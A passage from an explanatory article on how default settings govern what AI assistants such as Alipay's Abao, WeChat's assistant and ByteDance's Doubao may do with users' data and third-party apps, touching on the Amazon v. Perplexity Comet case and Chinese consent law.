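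The result may also depend on where a product runs. Comet runs on the user's own computer, but Meta's Muse works through a browser in Meta's cloud, so a court might find it harder to say in Muse's case that only the user accesses the shop. The decision may not be final, because Amazon asked on 18 August for the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw).

### What the defaults decide

Most people will never study these rules, so a product's default settings largely determine what its assistant may do. Zhang expects that few ordinary users of Abao will turn off its access. Those who leave it on accept Alipay's judgment that Abao should ask before making a payment but not before looking through their bills.

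Many users might have chosen differently, since the US participants in Wu and colleagues' study seldom gave an assistant lasting access to financial data. Chinese Alipay users may feel differently about an app that already holds their bills. But if even a large minority would rather be asked, Abao's default goes against their preference, and they may not find out until the assistant mentions an old purchase.

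WeChat's default makes the opposite mistake more likely, giving the assistant less access than the user would allow. Someone who would happily share everything has to grant access first, and may give up on the assistant before discovering what it can do. Too little access is easier to notice and correct than too much, because the user sees a task fail and can turn access on, whereas an assistant that reads too much just seems to work well. That is a good reason to leave access to personal data off by default and ask for it when a task first needs it.

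Defaults apply to developers too. WeChat leaves out developers who ignore its invitation, while ByteDance's assistant may operate the apps of developers who ignore its notice. Zhang doubts that the law supports ByteDance's approach, since China's Civil Code treats silence as agreement only where the law, the parties or their usual dealings provide for it. A large company with a legal department can easily send a refusal, but a small developer may never have heard of the protocol, so the apps that open by default could include many whose owners made no decision.

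The company can also change a default after the sale. On 14 September, when the notice period began, some owners of the first Doubao phone found that it would no longer hail cars or order food through the screen, although they had done nothing to change it. Several told China Entrepreneur that they were no longer used to doing these things by hand. A similar update could let an assistant do more without asking. China's rules call for clear boundaries between the three classes of decision. When a boundary changes overnight, it is clear to users only if the company tells them what has changed and asks before giving the assistant more freedom.
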